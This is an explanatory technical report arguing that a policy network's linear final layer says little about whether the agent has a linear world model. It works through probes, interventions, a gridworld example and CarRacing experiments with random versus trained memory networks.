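# Why a policy network's linear last layer says little about a linear world model

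## What a linear policy head is, and what "linear in the latent state" can mean

A policy network is a neural network that chooses actions for an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates software. It takes an observation, such as a camera image or a board position, and outputs a score or value for each possible action. Most of the computation in between is nonlinear and hard to interpret. But the final step is nearly always a linear map, so in most policy networks the action scores are a linear function of the last internal layer.

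"Linear" can describe the rule that picks the action, the way the network encodes facts about its environment, or the way that encoding changes over time. Whether a policy network's linear last layer implies that the agent has a linear model of its world depends on which of these is meant.

### From observation to action

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the state of an environment as a snapshot of all the information the agent needs to choose an action. The agent often observes only part of the state. In a 3D navigation task, for example, the full state may include the position and velocity of everything in the scene, while the observation covers only the agent's field of view.

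Suppose an agent plays a video game with four possible actions. The pixels of the screen enter the first hidden layer, which multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so on up the stack. The activations of the last hidden layer form a vector $h$, of perhaps 256 numbers, and the linear head turns $h$ into

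$$\ell = Wh + b.$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with one row of 256 weights per action, and $b$ is a list of four constants. The four entries of $\ell$ are the logits, one score per action. (Because of the constants a mathematician would call the map affine. Machine-learning usage says linear, and the difference does no harm here.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for each action $a$ given the observation $o$:

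$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\ell_{a'}}}.$$

The logits are linear in $h$, but the probabilities are not. With two actions, equal logits give each action 50%, a gap of 1 gives the favourite 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The logarithm of the odds between any two actions is still linear in $h$, because it equals the difference of their logits. The policy is nonlinear in the observation because the part of the network that computes $h$ is nonlinear, and two screens that differ by a few pixels can produce very different vectors $h$.

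Many agents have a second head, usually of the same form, that estimates future reward. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) typically used a network with one softmax output for the policy and one linear output for the value, with all other layers shared. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the value head as $w \cdot h + b$, a single number, and adds that a small multilayer network sometimes replaces it.

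The output of a multilayer head is still linear in the last hidden layer, but that layer comes later in the network. The agent in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) has a convolutional encoder for images and a recurrent network that carries a memory vector of 256 numbers from one time step to the next. Each of its two heads takes the outputs of both and applies a ReLU, a normalisation, a projection to 2,048 numbers, another ReLU, a residual block of two linear layers with ReLUs between and around them, and a final normalisation. A linear projection then produces action logits in one head and a single value in the other. The logits are therefore linear in the last normalised vector but not, in general, in the memory vector, which most people would call the agent's state. The chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) has a value head of the same kind,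 in which two layers compress the board to 128 numbers before a linear projection to three logits for win, draw and loss.

The description does not fit every policy. For continuous actions such as motor torques, the network usually outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, with the mean typically a linear function of $h$. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) points out that a Gaussian has only one peak, which is awkward when several different actions would work. The robot controller in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions over $K$ passes, subtracting predicted noise each time. When a robot arm can push a block by going round it to the left or to the right, the controller learns both options and follows one in each attempt. The network that predicts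 the noise may well end in a linear layer, but its output is only a correction to the current sequence, which the next pass corrects again, so no single matrix maps a hidden vector to the finished action.

### Latent states, probes and interventions

The latent state is whatever internal activations someone takes to summarise the agent's situation, so a claim about "the" latent state means little until it specifies the layer. It is also easy to confuse the latent state with the state of the environment, which exists whether or not anyone builds a network. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses $s_t$ for the underlying state of the environment at time $t$ and $z_t$ for the latent representation that an encoder computes from the agent's history of observations and actions.

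An independently defined variable is one that can be specified without looking at the network's activations, such as the position of a cart, the velocity of a ball or the contents of a board square. A linear probe is the standard test of whether activations carry such a variable. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations and the variable's true values on many inputs, and fit a linear regression or classifier that predicts the variable from the activations. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) probed for variables including a player's vertical position, velocity and rotation angle. It also added the probe's error to the training objective, and these three variables became easier to decode. How well a probe predicts a variable therefore depends on how the network was trained, even when the architecture stays the same.

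Why insist that the probe be linear, or at least simple? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the reason. If any function of the activations may serve as the probe, one can pick a function, call its output a model of the world, and be right by definition. A complicated probe might also do the interesting computation itself. (Simplicity is not enough on its own; probes need controls too.)

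A successful probe shows that information is present in a layer, but that information may not affect the network's behaviour. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one part of a layer holds a perfect map of the environment, but the rest of the network uses only the other part. To rule this out, researchers use an intervention, in which they edit the activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In an early example from 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

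Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call these two kinds of finding the formation and the use of a representation, and complain that the literature often conflates them. They count a variable as linearly represented at a layer if some linear map predicts it from that layer's activations with an average error below a stated tolerance. They count the representation as used if making a specified edit to it produces the corresponding change in the network's output.

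"World model" is the loosest of these terms. Zhu lists predictive dynamics models, learned simulators, video generators and even action policies among the things called world models. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner moves around a real living room, and the world model is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan, provided that a simple function recovers it from the activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action. This report combines the two definitions and uses "world model" to mean an internal representation of the environment's state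 together with a rule for how that state changes under actions.

Richens and colleagues also proved that some policies must contain a transition model. Their result covers agents that take goals as inputs and act in a finite, fully observed environment. If such an agent achieves sequences of many sub-goals at a rate not too far below the best possible, an algorithm can recover approximate transition probabilities from its choices alone. The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and infers from its choice which alternative was more likely to succeed. The guarantee tightens as the sequences grow longer, but there is no useful guarantee for agents that are competent only at immediate goals. The proof depends on the agent's competence over many goals and makes no assumptions about its architecture, so it applies whether or not the policy head is linear.

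### Three claims in one phrase

"Linear world model" can refer to three separate claims. Below, $z$ is the latent state, $s$ is a list of independently defined variables, and $a$ is the action.

1. The policy is a linear function of some latent state: $\ell = Wz + b$.
2. Independently defined environment variables are linear functions of the latent state: $s = Az + c$.
3. The latent state evolves by linear dynamics: $z_{t+1} = Fz_t + Ga_t$, or $z_{t+1} = F_a z_t$ with a separate matrix for each action.

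*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a linear policy for simulated driving and a shooting game. Its controller is a single linear layer that maps a compressed image and the hidden state of a memory network to an action. When $z$ is the last hidden layer of a policy network, the network's output is also linear in $z$, by construction.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) make the claim about environment variables in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. They count a representation as a world model "when it linearly recovers the world's latent variables", and they prove that a particular training method achieves this, up to a rotation, if the variables are independent and Gaussian and follow a simple random process. Linear dynamics appear in *LiND-JEPA* (2026), a system for planning from images that splits its latent state in two. A linear map that depends on the action advances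 one part, and a nonlinear predictor handles the other.

Researchers look for linearly encoded variables largely because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022. If a network represents a ball's velocity this way, a linear probe can read the velocity from the activations, and pushing the activations along the right direction should make the network behave as if the ball were moving faster.

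The linear representation hypothesis combines several claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes linear separability (a flat boundary divides the activations for one value of a concept from those for another) from the stronger idea that the concept has a consistent direction, and both from the idea that the vectors of simple concepts add up to those of compound ones. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that the weights a probe uses to read a variable out of the activations and the displacement that changes that variable are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. If the activations are rewritten in new coordinates, the two lists transform by different rules, so finding one does not automatically give the other.

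One known exception is the days of the week, which some language models encode on a circle that no single direction captures. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The layer matters especially for policy heads. The theoretical results that Lee and colleagues review derive linear structure from a softmax output and apply only to the last layer. Yet experiments have mostly found the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

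None of the three claims entails the others. If a latent state consists of exactly a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, both variables are linear functions of it, but its dynamics are nonlinear because gravity acts through the sine of the angle. A policy that pushes only when the pendulum strays more than ten degrees to either side is also nonlinear in that latent state. A latent state that never changes has linear dynamics, since each vector equals the one before, but it encodes nothing. Linear encoding and linear dynamics occur together in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, but only because the world they assume is itself linear, up to noise. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) accordingly tests the two parts of a world model separately, by decoding the state and by checking whether latent predictions stay consistent over many steps.

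*Extracting Latent State Representations with Linear Dynamics from Rich Observations* (2020) also separates the policy from the dynamics. It describes a small convolutional network trained for linear dynamics without using the reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then searched for a linear policy on top of the learned representation. In one reported comparison, it quickly found a policy about as good as that of Dreamer, an established agent that learns a latent dynamics model. The search could have failed, since nothing had shaped the representation to suit a linear policy. So "the policy is linear in the latent state" was here an empirical result about a representation that already existed.

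Suppose someone writes, "The agent's policy is linear in its latent state, so it has learned a linear model of its world." The first half may mean only that the last layer computes $Wh + b$. A reader who takes "latent state" to mean the environment's hidden positions and velocities will conclude that the network encodes those linearly. A control engineer, for whom a linear model is a rule that gives the next state, will infer linear dynamics. The literature makes both readings easy because Zhu uses "latent" for the network's encoding, while Klindt and colleagues use it for the world's true variables. The network's encoding can lack those variables altogether. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a latent state may keep exactly what the training objective needs and discard the geometric or physical quantities that a person would check.

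Ha and Schmidhuber avoid this mistake, although their system has both a linear model and a world model. The linear model is the controller. The world model consists of an image compressor and a recurrent network that predicts the next compressed image as a mixture of Gaussians, and both are nonlinear.

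## A gridworld policy: linear by construction, with or without a map

If "latent state" can mean the vector the network computes just before its output, then every policy, good or bad, is linear in its latent state, and the proof is two lines long.

### Why every policy is linear in some latent state

Let $f$ be any function that assigns a list of action scores to each state $s$. Define the latent state as $h(s) = f(s)$, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. Then

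$$f(s) = W\,h(s),$$

so $f$ is linear in $h$.

The argument holds for any $f$, including an excellent chess program or a table of random numbers. $h$ doesn't have to be a copy of the output either. For any invertible matrix $M$, setting $h = Mf$ and $W = M^{-1}$ gives the same scores, and the hidden units may then look nothing like action scores. Adding extra numbers to $h$ also leaves the scores unchanged if $W$ gives them zero weight.

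Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, face the same problem with value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state. They treat a deep network as a set of features $\phi$ followed by a linear map with weights $\theta$. Setting $\phi = V$ and $\theta = 1$ perfectly fits the value function $V$ of a single policy. They reject this representation as unsatisfying and instead look for a limited number of features from which linear maps can approximate the value functions of all policies in the environment. Features can fail that test because the targets no longer come from the features.

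A lookup table is linear for a different reason. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, a table with one entry per state is a special case of linear approximation. Each state has a feature that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the weights are the table entries. So a policy that someone typed in by hand, state by state, is also linear in a latent state.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a parallel result about causal abstraction, which says that a network implements an algorithm if some map translates its activations into the algorithm's variables and interventions on the two have matching effects. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network implements any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached a perfect score on language models with random weights. Requiring the map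 to be linear removes the problem, because the network determines the activations and the researcher chooses the variables, so a linear map between them may not exist. The same requirement doesn't help with $f = Wh$, where the map is already linear but $h$ has not been fixed.

If $h$ is fixed in advance, the claim that a policy is linear in $h$ can be false. Consider a 5 by 5 grid with columns $x = 1, \dots, 5$ from left to right, rows $y = 1, \dots, 5$ from bottom to top, and a goal in the top right corner. An agent goes right along the bottom row, up one, left along the second row, up one, and so on until it reaches the goal. Its policy is linear in $h = f$, as any policy is, but not in $h = (x, y)$. If it were linear in $(x, y)$, the log-odds of "right" against "left" would be a linear function of $x$ and $y$. In the middle column, "right" is more likely than "left" in rows 1 and 3, so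 the log-odds are positive there. A linear function that is positive in rows 1 and 3 is also positive in row 2, but the agent goes left in that row, so the log-odds there must be negative.

A second agent goes right until it reaches the last column and then goes up. A linear function of the coordinates can produce this behaviour. If "up" has a logit of $10(x - 4.5)$, "right" has a logit of 0 and the other two actions have $-10$, the correct action has the highest logit in every cell, though the exact probabilities vary a little from column to column. So we can tell the two agents apart by whether their logits are linear in the coordinates, but not by whether they are linear in some latent state.

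### Three networks with the same behaviour

Suppose the second agent observes a picture of 25 pixels, in which the pixel for its own cell is 1 and the rest are 0. Each of three networks, A, B and C, turns this picture into logits for up, down, left and right, in that order. In the 20 cells of the first four columns the logits are $(0, 0, 0, 5)$, and in the five cells of the last column they are $(5, 0, 0, 0)$. Softmax gives the intended action a probability of 98% and each of the others 0.7%. Every network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a linear head without bias terms. The ReLUs change nothing, because the hidden values are zero or positive.

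Network A copies the picture into its last hidden layer, a one-hot code of the 25 cells (exactly one unit is on). Each column of its $4 \times 25$ head holds the logits for one cell, so the head is the lookup table for the policy.

Network B computes the four logits in its hidden layer, and its head is the identity matrix. This is the construction from the proof.

Network C has six hidden units. Four hold the logits, and two hold the coordinates $x$ and $y$. Its head copies the logits and gives the coordinates zero weight. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) calls units like the coordinate units nuisance neurons. Their incoming weights can be anything, but their outgoing weights are zero, so adding them never changes a network's output.

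The networks have identical action probabilities in every cell, so watching the agent can't distinguish them, but probing can. In network A, a probe reads $x$ by multiplying each unit by its column number and adding up the results. Only one unit is active, so the sum is exactly $x$. In network C, the probe puts a weight of one on the $x$ unit and zero on everything else.

In network B the hidden vector takes only two values, so no probe, linear or not, can return more than two different answers. The probe for $x$ with the lowest squared error guesses 2.5 when the logits favour "right", since that is the average column of those cells, and 5 when they favour "up". These guesses explain half the variance in $x$ because the action is correlated with the column, even though no unit stores a coordinate. A probe for $y$ explains none of the variance. A researcher who got the 50% figure from a large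 network might well report a partial map. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that probes can succeed by picking up a feature that merely correlates with the variable of interest.

| Network | Last hidden layer | Variance in $x$ a linear probe explains | Variance in $y$ | Effect of changing the encoded column from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One-hot code of 25 cells | 100% | 100% | Action changes from right to up |
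| B | Four logits | 50% | 0% | No encoded column to change |
| C | Four logits, $x$ and $y$ | 100% | 100% | None |

The last column of the table describes an intervention. In network A, switching off the unit for cell (2, 3) and switching on the unit for (5, 3) makes the agent go up, as it would if it stood in the last column of the grid. In network C, changing the $x$ unit from 2 to 5 leaves the logits unchanged. Only A's head takes input from units that encode the agent's position. C also encodes the position but doesn't use it to compute the logits.

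Network A represents the agent's location, but not much of the geometry that a map would have. A linear probe on a one-hot code can recover any quantity that depends only on the cell, including the distance to the goal, the product $xy$ or a random number assigned to each cell. Any two one-hot codes are equally far apart, so the code for (2, 3) is no closer to the code for its neighbour (3, 3) than to the code for the opposite corner. Perfect decoding of $x$ therefore shows only that A keeps the cells separate.

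A world model requires a rule for what happens next, and none of the networks has one. One could write a linear rule for network A, because a matrix of zeros and ones can turn the code of any cell into the code of the cell that a given action leads to, but no layer of A contains that matrix. Network B's hidden vector doesn't hold enough information for any such rule. The vector is the same in columns 1 and 4, but a step to the right changes it from column 4 and not from column 1.

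### Counting the directions that are invisible to the head

The example generalises. Take any policy network with 25 hidden units, four actions and a linear head, and write $w_a$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to action $a$. Adding the same constant to all four logits multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits, and three differences fix all the others:

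$$\ell_a - \ell_{\text{left}} = (w_a - w_{\text{left}}) \cdot h + (b_a - b_{\text{left}}), \qquad a \in \{\text{up}, \text{down}, \text{right}\}.$$

So the action probabilities depend on $h$ through at most three linear coordinates. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ leaves the policy unchanged if $(w_a - w_{\text{left}}) \cdot \delta = 0$ for each of the three actions $a$ other than left. These are three linear equations in 25 unknowns, so the changes to the last hidden layer that don't affect the policy form a space of at least 22 dimensions.

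Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, call this space the effective null space of a head followed by a softmax. It contains every $\delta$ for which all entries of $W\delta$ are equal. In network A it has 23 dimensions, one more than the minimum, because "down" and "left" always have equal logits, so one of the three equations holds for every $\delta$. The space is spanned by differences between cells where the policy acts the same way, with 19 independent differences among the first 20 cells and four among the last five. Network C has three invisible directions out of six, which are $x$, $y$ and a uniform shift of the four logits. Network B has only the uniform shift.

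A uniform shift can mislead anyone who inspects raw outputs. A patch of the image that raises all four logits equally has no effect on behaviour, but a heatmap of what contributes to the "up" logit would highlight it. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studied a similar problem in networks that output a vector whose direction matters but whose length doesn't. On synthetic images, standard heatmaps placed up to 72% of their weight on a region that could change only the vector's length.

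In networks of realistic size, a larger share of directions cannot affect the choice of action. The Atari player in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) has 256 units in its last hidden layer and a linear output for each valid action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The outputs are action values, and the player normally picks the action with the highest value, so again only the differences between values affect the choice. Even with 18 actions, at least 239 of the 256 directions have no effect on it. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that must choose among four answers. At most four of the 2,047 to 4,095 directions, depending on the model, affect the answer logits.

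The count gives no such result for a language model's full vocabulary. GPT-2's head maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so it has more than enough rows to read every direction. Even so, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the head maps roughly a dozen of the 768 directions to nearly zero, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. These neurons lengthen the hidden vector without directly changing any logit, but GPT-2 rescales the vector before it reaches the head, so the extra length can still make the model's predictions less confident.

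The last hidden layer may feed more than the action output. A value head that shares the 25 hidden units reads one more direction, which leaves at least 21 unread. If the agent is recurrent and the same vector feeds into the next time step, a direction with no effect on the current action may affect later ones. The count also doesn't cover earlier layers. Network B has lost the row by its last hidden layer, but the row was in the input picture.

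The size of the invisible space also limits what one can infer about $h$ from behaviour. Under some theorems, the last hidden layer can be recovered from the outputs, up to a change of coordinates. But the theorem in Lee and Kondor (2026), *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, requires the head's rank to equal the number of hidden units. A head with four rows has a rank of at most four, so the theorem doesn't apply if $h$ has more than four units.

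### What training adds

The designer made the head linear before training began, so the logits are linear in $h$ when the weights are random and remain so after every update. Their linearity therefore doesn't show that the network has learned a linear world model. The hidden layer is still worth examining, because gradient descent shapes it to improve performance, and the result may be much more interesting than a copy of the logits.

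Training adds a constraint on the directions that the head reads. For the agent to behave well, the head's linear map must separate the hidden vectors of states that call for different actions. In the gridworld, a flat boundary in the space of $h$ must separate the last column from the other four. A random hidden layer might not allow this, so we do learn something about $h$ from an agent's success.

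The training objective determines how finely the hidden layer must distinguish cells. If the outputs are action values instead of logits, and future rewards count for less than immediate ones, the values shrink with distance from the goal. The hidden layer must then separate near cells from far ones, although it may still merge (2, 4) with (4, 2). More generally, *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) states that when an agent learns values without a model, two histories may share a latent state only if every action has the same optimal value in both. It lists the ability to predict the next latent state as a separate condition, which does not follow from this one.

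In the invisible directions the loss exerts no direct pull. A standard policy-gradient update raises or lowers the log-probability of an action $a$ that the agent has taken, and the gradient of that quantity with respect to the hidden vector is

$$\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o) = W^\top (e_a - \pi),$$

where $e_a$ has a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and $\pi$ is the vector of probabilities. The entries of $e_a - \pi$ sum to zero. For an invisible $\delta$, all entries of $W\delta$ equal some constant $c$, so the slope of the log-probability along $\delta$ is $c \times 0 = 0$. Imitation has the same blind spot. Yang and colleagues prove that a loss which compares only output distributions is zero whenever two last-layer vectors differ by an invisible direction. If network C were the teacher and network B the student, the student would already have a perfect score.

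Training can still move $h$ in those directions as a side effect, because the update changes the weights of earlier layers, and those weights affect both visible and invisible directions. The head also changes, so a direction that is invisible early in training may become visible later.

Other pressures on the unused directions mostly work against keeping an unused map. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) analyses linear heads in self-supervised image training. If the optimiser prefers solutions with small norms, as the paper assumes, then in the limit of long training the features shrink to the directions that the head reads. By the same logic, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) would remove the coordinates from network C and leave something like B.

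Noise in the weights has a similar effect. If the zero weight between C's $x$ unit and a logit drifts to 0.1, that logit is off by up to 0.5, an error that B cannot make. Braun and colleagues proved that, in two-layer linear networks, tolerance to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, whereas good generalisation and tolerance to noisy inputs do not. They also altered the hidden activations of a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits so that a plot of them resembled two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class.

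A trained network can resemble C by keeping useful information that its head does not use. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) split the features of trained image networks into the part that a linear head used and the part it did not. On every dataset except ImageNet, the unused part was more useful for later classification than the head's output. How much such information trained policies keep is an empirical question.

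The gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses also appears outside the head's weights. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little of the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the prediction.

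## CarRacing: one linear controller on trained and untrained memory networks

In the gridworld, each hidden layer was trained together with its policy. Ha and Schmidhuber instead trained the latent state of their 2018 car-racing agent first, then searched for a linear policy on top of it. Their linear controller drove very well, so its inputs must have contained the information needed to drive. Other researchers then replaced parts of the agent with untrained networks, which shows how much of that success depended on a learned model of the game.

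### How the agent works

CarRacing is a top-down driving game with a new random track in every episode. *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (Chang and Futagami, 2019) describes the scoring. About 300 tiles cover the track, and 1,000 points are split equally among them. The car earns a tile's points by reaching it and loses 0.1 points per frame. The episode ends when the car has reached every tile or after 1,000 frames, so a car that completes the track scores at least 900. The game counts as solved when an agent averages 900 over 100 consecutive tracks, which leaves room for very few mistakes.

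Ha and Schmidhuber proceeded in four steps:

1. They let an agent act at random for 10,000 episodes and recorded the frames and actions.
2. They trained an image encoder to compress each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a code $z$ of 32 numbers, from which a decoder could roughly reconstruct the frame.
3. They trained a recurrent network, with a state $h$ of 256 numbers, to predict the next code from the current code, the action and $h$.
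4. They froze both networks and searched for a linear controller that maps $z$ and $h$ to steering, acceleration and braking:

$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\ h_t] + b_c.$$

The action is linear in $z$ and $h$ except for a final tanh, which squashes each output into its permitted range. Each of the three outputs has 288 weights and one constant, for $3 \times 289 = 867$ parameters, or about 0.02% of the total.

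| Component | Parameters | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder and decoder | 4,348,547 | Reconstructing frames |
| Recurrent network | 422,368 | Predicting the next code |
| Linear controller | 867 | Game score |

CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that needs no gradients, searched for the 867 numbers. In each generation, 64 candidate controllers drove 16 tracks each, and CMA-ES used the best scorers to generate the next 64. After 1,800 generations, the best controller averaged 906 over 100 random tracks, with a spread of ±21 across tracks. The highest score on the public leaderboard had been 838.

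### Why this looks like evidence about the world model

A linear map cannot recognise a bend in the road from pixels, so $z$ and $h$ must already hold that information in a form that a linear map can use. The reward did not influence either of them, and the recurrent network was trained only to predict. A natural explanation for the good driving is that the agent has learned how its world behaves.

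An ablation seems to confirm this. When Ha and Schmidhuber gave the controller only $z$, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632 ± 251. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they say that adding $h$ improved the driving because it gives the controller information about "what to expect in the future".

But removing $h$ takes away 256 inputs, the nonlinear processing that produced them, all memory of earlier frames, and whatever the network gained from learning to predict. Part of the drop in score has nothing to do with memory or prediction, because a controller with only $z$ as input and a hidden layer of 40 units scored 788 ± 141, which recovers more than half of the lost points.

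The agent's design gives another reason for doubt. In CarRacing, the controller receives $h$ but not the predicted code, and it learned to drive in the real game, so the predictions play no part in the driving once the recurrent network is trained. To test whether learning to predict improved $h$, one has to run the agent with the same recurrent network left untrained.

### The same controller on untrained networks

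In 2018, Corentin Tallec, Léonard Blier and Diviyan Kalainathan reimplemented the agent and scored 860 ± 120 on CarRacing. They then left the recurrent network at its random initial weights, evolved a new linear controller on top, and scored 870 ± 120. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) cites this comparison as a motivation for its own experiments.

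A gap of ten points is small compared with a spread of 120, so random weights are probably no better than trained ones. There is also no sign that learning to predict helped. However, neither version reached 900, and training might still matter for the last few corners. The gap to the original score may just reflect a shorter search. According to *world models experiments* (2018), a guide to reproducing the original results, 150 to 200 generations give about 880, while 900 might take weeks.

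Tallec and colleagues still used a trained image encoder. Chang and Futagami left that untrained too. Their approach comes from reservoir computing, in which a recurrent network with fixed random weights (the reservoir) processes a sequence and only a readout, traditionally linear, learns anything. In their agent, a random convolutional network turns each frame into a vector $c_t$ of 512 numbers, and a reservoir state $r_t$ of another 512 numbers follows the rule

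$$r_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,r_t + \alpha \tanh(P c_t + Q r_t).$$

The matrices $P$ and $Q$ are random and fixed, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly new input replaces old. A linear controller on $c_t$ and $r_t$, evolved with CMA-ES, scored 901 ± 20 over 100 random tracks, which solves the game. Without the reservoir, it scored 864 ± 79. A year later, Chang and Futagami (2020) reported 902 ± 21 for the full system in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*.

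| Experiment | Image features | Memory | Score with a linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Trained, 32 numbers | None | 632 ± 251 |
| Original agent | Trained, 32 numbers | Trained | 906 ± 21 |
| Reproduction | Trained, 32 numbers | Trained | 860 ± 120 |
| Reproduction | Trained, 32 numbers | Random | 870 ± 120 |
| Fully random features | Random, 512 numbers | None | 864 ± 79 |
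| Fully random features | Random, 512 numbers | Random | 901 ± 20 |

Training made the features more compact. The random system feeds 1,024 numbers to its controller, against 288 in the original, so its controller needs 3,075 weights. The random system also learned more slowly in Chang and Futagami's comparison, reaching stable high scores after about 400 generations, against about 250 for the agent with trained features. Efficiency is therefore a reason to train the networks, but a good score from a linear controller isn't evidence that they were trained.

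An untrained network is therefore the natural control for claims of this kind, as it is for probes. It has the same architecture, memory and controller, and lacks only what the trained network learned. If the score stays the same, the linear controller's success is not evidence of a learned world model.

### How a random network can encode velocity

A single frame shows where the car is but not how fast it is moving, and the code $z$ comes from a single frame. A recurrent network can supply the missing velocity without training, because its state mixes the current frame with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues write out the linear case. If the state starts at zero and $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, then

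$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B o_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} A^{t-k} B\, o_k.$$

If the powers of $A$ shrink, each observation leaves a trace that fades with time.

A network with one unit is enough to show how velocity gets in. Suppose the observation is the car's position $p$ on a straight road, and at each step the unit halves its old value and adds the new position. If the car has been parked at position 10 for a long time, the unit holds $10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = 20$. If the car has just arrived at position 10 at a speed of one per frame, the unit holds $10 + 9/2 + 8/4 + 7/8 + \dots = 18$. The current observation is the same in both cases, but the unit's value differs because the earlier positions differ. At any constant speed $v$ the unit settles at $h = 2p - 2v$, so

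$$v = p - \tfrac{1}{2}h,$$

which is linear in the current position and the state.

The factor of one half is not special. If the unit keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its old value, with $\lambda$ anywhere between 0 and 1, the velocity is

$$v = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,\bigl(p - (1-\lambda)h\bigr).$$

A different random $\lambda$ only changes the weights that the controller has to find. This is why training the unit is unnecessary.

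If the speed stays constant, the next position is also linear in these quantities, since $p + v = 2p - \tfrac{1}{2}h$. So a linear readout can recover information about the near future from a network that never learned to predict anything. Ha and Schmidhuber's remark about what to expect in the future may be true of their $h$, but it would also be true of this unit.

The unit's update rule is linear, but it requires the next position as an input to compute the next value of $h$. A world model's transition rule would have to compute that position from the current state and the action, so the unit does not have linear dynamics in the world-model sense.

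In the real agents, the inputs are image features and the recurrent networks are nonlinear, so the velocity readout is only approximate, but the same mixing still occurs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, with all its gate weights set to zero. At every step, it averages its old state with a newly computed candidate state.

*Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025) uses a task that measures how far back such a memory reaches. A reservoir receives a sequence of symbols, and a readout must recover the symbol that arrived $d$ steps earlier from the current state. The larger the $d$ at which the readout still succeeds, the greater the memory. Wang and colleagues had agents recall a single bit at the end of an episode. The agents succeeded every time at delays of up to 256 steps with an untrained linear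 recurrent network, and up to 512 steps with a trained one.

### When random features are not enough

In a similar experiment with random features, Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, used the original agent's architecture, left the encoder and the recurrent network at random weights, and evolved only the controller. The car did not learn to drive, and Chang and Futagami put its best average score during training below 200.

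The random encoder is the most likely cause. Risi and Stanley built on the code of Tallec and colleagues, whose agent performed well with a random recurrent network but had a trained encoder. Risi and Stanley also trained a decoder on the random encoder's 32-number codes, but it could not reconstruct the track. If $z$ doesn't contain the shape of the road, a memory of past codes can't recover it. Chang and Futagami's random encoder outputs sixteen times as many numbers, so it can preserve more of the image. However, the two experiments also used different search methods and different random weights, so they don't settle the cause.

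In the same study, Risi and Stanley evolved all three components together to maximize game score and reached 903 ± 72 without training the recurrent network to predict. They found that the network's activity changed most near corners and took this as a sign that the agent relied on prediction there. It may have, but the view also changes most near corners, and any network with a memory might respond to that change.

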